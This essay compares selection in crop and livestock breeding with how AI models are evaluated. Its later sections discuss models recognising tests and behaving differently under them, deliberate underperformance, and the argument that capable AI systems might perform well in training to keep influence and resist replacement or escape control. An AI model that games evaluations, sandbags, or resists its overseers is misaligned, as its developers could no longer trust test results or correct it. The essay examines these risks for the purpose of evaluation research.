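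The maize pilot, CIMMYT's *On-farm-Maize Select*, will estimate r between stations and farms directly. CIMMYT expects farm selection to produce more gain on farms if r is 0.8 or less. By Falconer's formula, with equal selection intensity, that would require the farm trials to be at least 80% as accurate as the station trials. Comparing maize bred by each method from the same starting population would be a more direct test, but CIMMYT left this for a second phase that still needed approval.

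### Farmers as judges

*Participatory breeding* changes where the trial is held and also has farmers help to choose the lines. A farmer may reject a high-yielding bean because it cooks slowly or sells badly. If farmers valued yield and cooking quality equally and the two were genetically unrelated, even a perfect measure of farm yield would have a correlation of only 0.71 with what farmers want. Asking farmers can therefore raise r even when moving the trial would not.

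How much farmer participation helps depends on when and where farmers take part. In many schemes, they compare varieties that are close to release, after breeders have discarded most of the lines. In others, breeders bring farmers to a station to choose plants by eye. This can reveal which traits farmers value, but the plants still grow under station conditions. Werner and colleagues point out that some participatory programmes sample relatively few farmers. A line chosen on a few farms may suit them and still do poorly elsewhere.

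Kwesiga and colleagues involve farmers from the first stage of testing. Each farmer compares three kinds of bean and explains which is best, while extension officers, who advise farmers locally, help collect the measurements. A ranking of three contains less information than three weighed harvests, and people disagree about taste, so the gain in r could come with a loss of heritability. Ceccarelli's barley programme changed both who selected the plants and where, so it could not separate the two effects. To do that, breeders and farmers would have to choose independently from the same plots on farms.

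### Testing the relatives of breeding animals

De Hollander and colleagues report that Cobb-Vantress sent about 30% of the broilers from each hatch to commercial conditions and kept their siblings in the biosecure unit as candidates. The company took the proportion from the earlier simulations by Chu, Alemu and colleagues, who had assumed an r of 0.5 or 0.7.

Their published figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. In the biosecure unit, the heritability of weight was 0.34 and its genetic correlation (r) with commercial weight was 0.59, so a bird's own weight predicts its merit in commercial housing with an accuracy of 0.59 × √0.34 = 0.34. The data include about 15 birds per mother in commercial housing, where heritability was 0.37. The average weight of 15 full siblings there would predict a candidate's merit with an accuracy of about 0.62, if mothers have no lasting effect on their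 chicks' weight.

Suppose the company needs 50 parents from every 1,000 birds. Sibling tests use 300 of those birds, so the company must choose the parents from the remaining 700, which lowers selection intensity from 2.06 to 1.91. Accuracy rises proportionally much more than intensity falls, so the expected gain in commercial housing is about two-thirds larger than without the tests.

That estimate overstates the value of a test based on pedigree alone. Full siblings inherit different halves of each parent's genes, but without measurements of their own they all get the same prediction. The company would keep whole families, which reduces the effective selection intensity and increases inbreeding. Markers help by showing which variants each candidate inherited.

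Genotyping every bird is expensive, so De Hollander and colleagues tested cheaper plans. When they used genotypes from only a quarter of the commercial birds, split equally between the heaviest and the lightest, the candidates' estimated breeding values had a correlation of 0.94 with those based on every bird's genotype. A random quarter gave 0.91. Choosing extremes also exaggerated the estimated differences between candidates, which could mislead a breeder who compares them with birds from another analysis.

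### Predicting performance across environments

Sibling tests add one environment, while a reaction-norm model, like those for Nellore cattle, can cover a range of them. The breeder can then select on predicted merit in customers' conditions, which can raise r. However, the model must also estimate the slope of every animal's response to the environment, which requires many relatives in contrasting environments.

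*Multiple trait breeding programs with genotype-by-environment interactions based on reaction norms* shows how to weight such predictions according to customers' conditions. Suppose 60% of a pig company's customers have fully commercial conditions and 40% have conditions halfway between those and the breeding unit's. If better performance is worth the same to all customers, merit in commercial conditions should get a weight of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and merit in the breeding unit should get 0.2.

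A model that fits past records better does not always predict better. In *Genotype-by-environment interaction of fertility traits in Danish Holstein cattle*, Zhang, Kargo and colleagues (2019) fitted reaction norms to four fertility traits in 1,775 dairy herds. For every trait, the fit was significantly better than that of a model that ignored differences in slope. They then predicted the fertility of the 355 youngest bulls' daughters and correlated the predictions with the results.

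| Trait | Without slopes | With slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Calving to first insemination | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| First to last insemination | 0.218 | 0.228 |
| Inseminations per conception | 0.248 | 0.236 |
| No repeat insemination within 56 days | 0.127 | 0.117 |

These changes are too small to matter much to a breeder. Most of the herds were too alike for slopes to be useful. Between herds at the 20th and 80th percentiles, r was at least 0.97 for all four traits, and it fell to about 0.8 for three of them only between herds at the 1st and 99th. Adding marker data helped more. In the model without slopes, it raised accuracy for inseminations per conception from 0.154 to 0.248.

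The Danish test predicted new bulls in known herds. Predicting performance in a place or season with no trial is harder. *Boosting Genomic Prediction Transferability with Sparse Testing* combined wheat data from CIMMYT's station at Ciudad Obregón in Mexico with part of the data from India to predict the rest of the Indian yields. With half the Indian data held back, adding the Mexican records increased the correlation between predicted and actual yields by at least 219%.

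An increase that large means the correlation started below about 0.32, since it can't exceed 1. Picking the best lines improved much less, by 18% for the top tenth. Mexican records helped more when they came from seasons close to the Indian ones, and unrelated data could make the predictions worse.

How breeders divide the data affects how good such a model appears. If they hold back random plots for testing, the model can draw on other plots from the same site and season, where related lines met the same drought or disease. A farmer choosing seed for next year has no data from that season. To test the model for that choice, breeders have to hold back whole seasons, and to test it for a new district, they have to hold back whole sites.

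### Conditions that no one has sampled

Even a perfect sample of farms covers only the seasons in which breeders ran the trials. Suppose the variance between lines is 1 for differences that hold across seasons and 0.5 for differences specific to one season. Trials on an unlimited number of farms in a single season could reach an accuracy of at most 0.82 for later seasons. Two seasons would raise the limit to 0.89 and four to 0.94, but each extra season delays the variety by a year.

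The mixture of seasons can also change. Cooper and colleagues expect climate change to alter how often each type of environment occurs, and they call for breeders to urgently account for this when designing trials. A moderate change among familiar conditions might do little harm. In the earlier example, trials matched to a region with 60% dry seasons would still correlate with that region at r = 0.96 if dry seasons rose to 80%.

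Conditions outside the old range are more dangerous. When Atlin and Frey sowed oats late, exposing them to summer heat, yields had an r of only 0.06 with early-sown yields. If seasons like that went from absent to one in five, and genetic differences were as large in them as in ordinary seasons, r between the old trials and the new mix of seasons would be about 0.97. It would fall to 0.73 at one in two and 0.30 at four in five. Because the decline is slow at first, a programme could do well for years before its trials became a poor guide.

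Breeders can partly prepare for more heat by sowing trials late or testing in hotter regions, but they can't measure resistance to a strain of disease that doesn't exist yet. They also can't learn from trials whether farmers will gain irrigation, lose access to a fungicide or start growing two crops together. If breeders can anticipate such a change, they can run some trials under those conditions and weight them by how likely they think the change is, but the weights are guesses rather than measured frequencies.

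Faster breeding reduces how far ahead breeders have to guess farm conditions. Kwesiga and colleagues hope that early testing on farms will help shorten the bean breeding cycle from 7–10 years to 3–4. A variety would then reach farmers while conditions were closer to those of its trials, though many farmers would keep growing it long afterwards.

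## What the breeding case says about tests of AI systems

Like plant and animal breeders, AI developers have to judge candidates before they know the conditions of use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data or conditions on which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Much recent concern about AI tests focuses more narrowly on the possibility that a system might recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A wheat line cannot recognise a test, so the breeding results show how misleading a test can be even without that problem.

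### The comparison, term by term

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers to questions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Suppose a hospital wants to choose one of twenty language models to answer patients' questions, and ranks them by score on a medical benchmark.

| Breeding | The hospital's choice |
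|---|---|
| Candidate lines | Candidate models |
| Selection environment (the station) | The benchmark |
| Target environment (the farm) | Conversations with patients |
| Genetic value in an environment | A model's average score over unlimited questions or conversations of that kind |
| Heritability | The share of the variation in scores that reflects differences in those averages |
| r | The correlation across models between their averages on the benchmark and with patients |

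With these substitutions, Falconer's ratio applies to the hospital's choice. Suppose r is 0.7, and a long benchmark measures a model's average with an accuracy (h) of 0.95. If a small trial with patients has an accuracy of only 0.6, CR/R is 0.7 × 0.95/0.6 = 1.11, and the hospital would do slightly better using the benchmark. If it can run a trial with an accuracy of 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.83 and the trial is the better choice.

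However, r describes how candidates rank, not how well any one of them performs. If every model answers 20 percentage points fewer questions correctly with patients than on the benchmark, r is 1, but a model that scored 90% on the benchmark would score 70% with patients and fail an 80% standard. This matters more for AI than for crops. A farmer will sow some variety anyway, so the breeder mainly needs to find the best one available. A developer can decide not to release even the best model, so the developer needs to know how that model will behave in use.

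### Where the comparison breaks down

Breeders choose among variants that already exist, whereas AI developers mostly train a model by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. The forum post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy* counts this as a major difference, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear. The breeder's equation therefore can't predict how much a model will improve in training. The comparison with breeding holds only when developers choose among finished models or among several versions of one model.

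Direct training also allows an error that has no close equivalent in a field trial. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, the model can learn them, which raises its score without improving how well it works in use. Developers can include them by accident, because benchmarks circulate on the web.

Models are also often related. Those from one company may share training data and a basic design, so they are more like sister lines than unrelated ones. Larger models tend to do better at most tasks. A correlation between two tests may therefore be due mostly to differences in size and family, and could disappear among models of the same size.

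The AI case is simpler in one respect, because the released model can be an exact copy of the tested one, whereas mating breaks up some of the gene combinations that made the selected animals perform well. Regression to the mean still occurs in both cases. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 200 questions, and each version would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 76% on the test, but only about 70% on new questions of the same kind.

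### How well one set of scores predicts another

Performance in use is hard to measure, so most of the evidence compares one test with another. The best-known study, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), compared the accuracy of many image-recognition models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife. Encouragingly, the two accuracies were strongly correlated, whatever the models' design, amount of training data or length of training.

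The correlation can be strong even when accuracy generally falls a lot, as in the hospital example, but it can also be weak or negative. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for images of tissue. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A reversal could happen with image classifiers that recognise cows partly by the grass around them. Relying on grass helps on pictures from farms and hurts on pictures from beaches, like a gene whose effect reverses between environments. If the classifiers differ mainly in how much they rely on grass, the best ones on farm pictures will be the worst on beach pictures.

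How similarly two tests rank language models depends heavily on the tests. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as productivity assistants, ranks them much as two sets of difficult exam questions do, with rank correlations above 0.9. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, is 0.74. These comparisons used 24 or 31 models.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests longer conversations in European languages, found less agreement. Five of its models also had scores on other tests, which gives ten pairs to compare. Its ranking agreed with that of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on eight of the ten pairs, but with that of BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, on only five. A random ranking would agree on at least eight pairs about one time in nine, so even the agreement with LMArena could be luck.

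Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran a larger comparison, closer in design to the crop studies. They gave 23 models four well-known benchmarks of everyday knowledge and then eight further tasks that should draw on the same knowledge, such as working out what a person wrongly believes or whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. Those two tasks showed the clearest positive correlations with the benchmarks. Benchmark scores predicted performance on the other six much less reliably, and for one task some of the correlations were significantly negative.

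Across the comparisons, a model's rank changed by an average of six places between benchmark and task. The average change between two random orders of 23 models would be 7.7 places, so choosing a model by these benchmarks would often have been little better than choosing at random. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared, on average, little more than one model at best.

Part of this disagreement is measurement error, as with bulls that have too few daughters. The smallest task had 31 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies on that task had a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect benchmark would correlate at only about 0.74 with the measured scores. The correlation would be somewhat higher in practice, because all the models answer the same questions. Correcting for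 measurement error would raise the weak positive correlations but could not make the negative ones positive.

The 23 models came from six families. If the models were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.11. If models in the same family were near copies of one another, the effective sample size would be only six, and the standard error would be about 0.23. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained significant. They had too few models to rule out a specific link between the benchmarks and the tasks, but general ability could explain much of the correlation they found.

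They also tried four revised benchmarks, whose makers had removed or rewritten questions to fix known faults. Three of the four ranked the models much as the originals had, and none was reliably better at predicting results on the later tasks. Breeders would expect this from a change that raises h but not r, such as levelling the soil on a research station.

Models can also perform equally well in testing but differ in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem, called *underspecification*. In the earlier wheat model, lines with all the good variants that have an effect at the station perform equally well there but can still differ on farms. A buyer has the same problem when every leading model scores near 100% on a benchmark. More questions of the same kind won't help, because the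 models no longer differ in anything those questions measure.

### When people use the models

A trial with people resembles actual use more closely than a second benchmark does. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes one such trial, by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Three language models did well on the scenarios when tested without human users. But people who used the models were no better than the control group at deciding what care to seek, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

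The researchers traced the problem to the conversations. Users and models gave each other incomplete information, and users had difficulty acting on the models' suggestions. A benchmark question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, whereas a worried person may leave out the symptom that matters. This resembles the difference between a well-tended plot and a farm where the farmer sows late.

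Expert users don't necessarily close the gap. The same article describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. A trial this small could have missed a moderate benefit.

Both results concern the level of performance, and neither shows that the ranking of models changes when people use them. Similarly, a large yield gap between station and farms doesn't show that breeders chose the wrong variety. To estimate r, researchers would have to test many models with people, because three models give only three pairs to compare. The public's decisions were also simulated, so the trial resembles a station, though it is a better test than a list of exam questions.

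### A test can mislead without being anticipated

None of these gaps requires a model to know that it is being tested. A *non-strategic gap* is a difference between tested and later performance that does not depend on the tested object detecting or anticipating the test. The breeding case supports a short argument that such gaps are possible:

1. Crops cannot anticipate a trial.
2. Trials of crops nevertheless give misleading results.
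3. So a test can mislead without any anticipation by the thing tested.

A test can fail to predict performance elsewhere even when the thing being tested doesn't anticipate the test. In Atlin and Frey's oat trials, performance in early sowings barely predicted which lines would do best in late sowings, and oats can't anticipate a trial. Plants are very different from language models, but one counterexample is enough to show that anticipation isn't necessary. The same failure occurs in simple AI systems. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them has no concept of a test, yet it can still fail on pictures of cows on a beach.

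The argument does not show how large the gap is for AI. Even in those oats, r ranged from near zero to about 1 depending on the stress, so breeding offers no typical figure to apply to language models. Developers can still divide the gap into parts, as breeders do. They can retest a model on fresh questions of the same kind to measure regression to the mean, then compare several models under both sets of conditions to separate a general fall in scores from a change of rank.

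A gap is also poor evidence of strategy when ordinary causes often produce one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model adjusts its behaviour to tests, and that a certain gap appears in 90% of models that do so and 60% of those that don't. Finding the gap raises the probability only to 14%. If the gap appeared in 5% of models that don't adjust their behaviour, finding it would raise the probability to 67%. An evaluator who wants to detect strategy therefore needs to know how large the gaps from ordinary causes usually are.

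Dismissing a gap because crops show gaps too would be just as mistaken. The fact that a test can mislead without strategy doesn't rule out strategy, and a single model can have both kinds of gap. A more informative experiment would keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the gap does not count as non-strategic in the sense defined above. Even then, the model may not be pursuing a goal, since it may have learned from its training text that exam questions call for cautious answers.

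### Could developers manage the gap as breeders do?

Breeders improved yields long before anyone could read a plant's DNA. To use Falconer's formula, they need to measure performance and know something about which candidates are related, but they don't need to know what any gene does. Someone might argue that AI developers can therefore manage the gap between test results and performance in use without understanding how their models work. They would measure how well each benchmark predicts performance in use, give more weight to the best predictors, and choose models accordingly.

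Part of this plan seems to work. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweights existing benchmarks so that their totals rank models in an order chosen in advance, such as one based on human judgments. A breeder might reweight trial sites in a similar way. In experiments covering 4,576 models and six benchmarks, weights derived from small and medium-sized models also ranked much larger ones accurately. But the preferences came from seven *reward models*, which developers train to predict which answers people will like. The target was therefore another set of automatic scores, and the experiments did not show that the new weights predict performance in use.

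The breeders' method also depends on two assumptions that breeders seldom have to state. One is that past correlations hold for new candidates, which is only roughly true even in breeding, because selection changes the correlations. Gevers and Daelemans tested this assumption for language models by fitting their predictions on five model families and applying them to the sixth. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for anything worse.

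R² for accuracy on the false-belief task rose from about −0.28 to 0.48 when the everyday-knowledge benchmarks were added to model size and unrelated tests. For sarcasm and one other social task, R² stayed negative whichever benchmarks were added. Past correlations carried over to a new family of models for some tasks but not others, and a developer could not have known which without running the check. All 23 models had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights and none is a leading system today, so the result may not hold for the models that matter most.

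The other assumption is that candidates respond to the conditions of the trial and not to being tested. Breeders don't check this because it is obvious for crops, but it is now in doubt for language models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them can tell evaluations from real use at rates well above chance, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also describes this ability.

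A simple model shows what recognition could do to r. Let u be how well a model behaves in use, and let g be how much better it behaves when it recognises a test, so that its test score is u + g. If g is the same for every model, r stays at 1. The test still ranks the models correctly, but it makes all of them look better than they are, and a developer might release one that should have failed. If g varies between models independently of u, then

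r = σu/√(σu² + σg²)

where σu and σg are the standard deviations of u and g. With equal standard deviations, r is 0.71. If models that behave worse in use also improve more under test, r falls further. When the improvement exactly makes up the difference, all the models get the same score and the test can't distinguish them.

Li and colleagues note that recognition can also make g negative. A model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of ability. So an evaluator can't correct for recognition by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

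Models' ability to recognize tests also weakens the assumption about past correlations. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of three commercial families, the newest model tested did best. If developers estimated r from older models that barely respond to being tested, with σg at a fifth of σu, they would get 0.98. If σg then equaled σu in the next generation, r would drop to 0.71, and the developers would learn this only after people had begun using the new models.

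These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The true σg could be close to zero even in a model that recognises tests well. Some of the recognition also rests on superficial cues. Every model rated conversations written by one of Anthropic's Claude models as most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

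Evaluators already treat models' recognition of tests as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A breeder whose trial matches farms poorly can still use the results after estimating r, but the evaluator had no such estimate for a model that might have been responding to the test itself.

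### Plants respond to cues too

Like AI systems, plants behave differently in response to cues, such as day length or shade, an ability called plasticity. But breeders can reproduce the cue in a trial, for example by simulating shade with a coloured lamp, and measure the response.

The same approach works for AI systems that respond to a specific cue. If a model gives riskier answers late in a long conversation, evaluators can test it in long conversations. If it is careless with code when a user is in a hurry, evaluators can test it with hurried requests. They don't need to know why the model responds to the cue, just as a breeder doesn't need to understand the pigment a plant uses to detect light.

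A system that infers it is being tested is harder to deal with, because its response doesn't depend on any one cue. A shaded plant responds to the colour of the light, whatever produced it, but a language model can use anything that distinguishes a test from real use, such as an improbable story, a tidy set of files or a request that looks designed to tempt it. When evaluators remove one of these signs, the others remain. To observe what the model does when it believes the situation is real, they need a test that it can't distinguish from real use.

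It is difficult but sometimes possible to make a test that a model takes for real use. Even the best model in Li and colleagues' experiment would put about one in nine pairs of transcripts in the wrong order. Evaluators could plot a model's behaviour against how strongly it suspects each situation is a test, as in a reaction norm, and extend the line to estimate its behaviour when it suspects nothing. But the tests that look most real may also differ in subject or difficulty, and if the model recognises nearly all the tests, the line near zero suspicion is a guess.

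Evaluators can also take real conversations and replace only the last part with the tested model's replies. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages and found that the ratings still depended on which family of models had written the original conversation, so traces of a conversation's origin can remain after quite thorough editing.

Researchers could also produce the cue inside the model. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered internal activity associated with recognising tests, which changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is the closest equivalent of the coloured lamp. But it requires access to the model's internals and finding the relevant activity, so researchers can no longer claim to manage the gap without understanding the system. They also have to check that the change stopped the model from recognising the test, rather than only from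 saying that it had.

Animals are an intermediate case. A dog may stay off the sofa only while its owner is in the room, but the owner can leave a camera running. The equivalent for AI is monitoring real use, which doesn't depend on fooling the model with an artificial situation. Monitoring can reveal misbehaviour that tests missed, but only after the model is in a position to do harm, and only if the people watching can recognise the harm.

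### Selective breeding as a comparison for AI training

Some writers on AI also compare breeding to training, in reply to an argument from evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that natural selection shaped humans purely for reproduction, yet people use contraception. They conclude that training an AI system to behave well gives little assurance that it will want what its developers wanted.

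The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and thinks animal breeding would be a better one. He expects that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the descendants would quite probably have those traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. He thinks that if the friendliest and cleverest descendants ran the programme carefully at each stage, it might fail only at abilities far beyond those of humans today.

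*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* points out that developers choose the texts and rewards from which a model learns, just as breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and reproduce. It cites dogs as fairly reassuring evidence, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, but concedes that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace humans with better owners. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, applies the idea of domestication to AI and argues that selection by people with foresight, for traits such as docility, need not produce the drives for dominance and self-preservation typical of evolved creatures.

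The breeding evidence supports the more modest part of Christiano's view. Improvements in cattle usually carry over at least partly to other conditions, though often less as the conditions become more different. But this evidence concerns traits such as milk and calving, not friendliness, and no breeder has measured any trait across a change as large as the one from present human abilities to far greater ones. Christiano lists the point among disagreements that he states mostly without argument.

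Critics of the comparison reply that selection controls only the traits that someone is watching. Breeders got the flat faces they wanted in pugs and bulldogs, but breathing problems came with them. Critics add that a dog breeder starts from an animal whose traits vary within known limits, whereas no one knows the limits for AI. They also note that people have domesticated very few species, so dogs may be a lucky case. Defenders answer that neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions and that separate training runs often give similar results. These tendencies make the outcome of training more predictable, but it may still differ from what the developers intended.

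A further objection is that developers cannot convincingly rehearse the last change of environment, when a capable AI system might have options it never had in training, such as escaping human control. Christiano answers worries about a sudden jump by arguing that developers can keep training as abilities gradually increase, so no single step has to be large. A breeder who selects again in each new set of conditions does much the same. The method works as long as the developer or breeder can tell good candidates from bad ones at every step.

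Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of ability, AI systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because performing well helps a system keep its influence. They would do equally well in every test, for a reason that doesn't apply to wheat. Crop trials can't warn breeders about a new strain of disease either, but farmers who lose a harvest to one can sow another variety the following year. The critics worry that a sufficiently capable AI system might not let people replace it.
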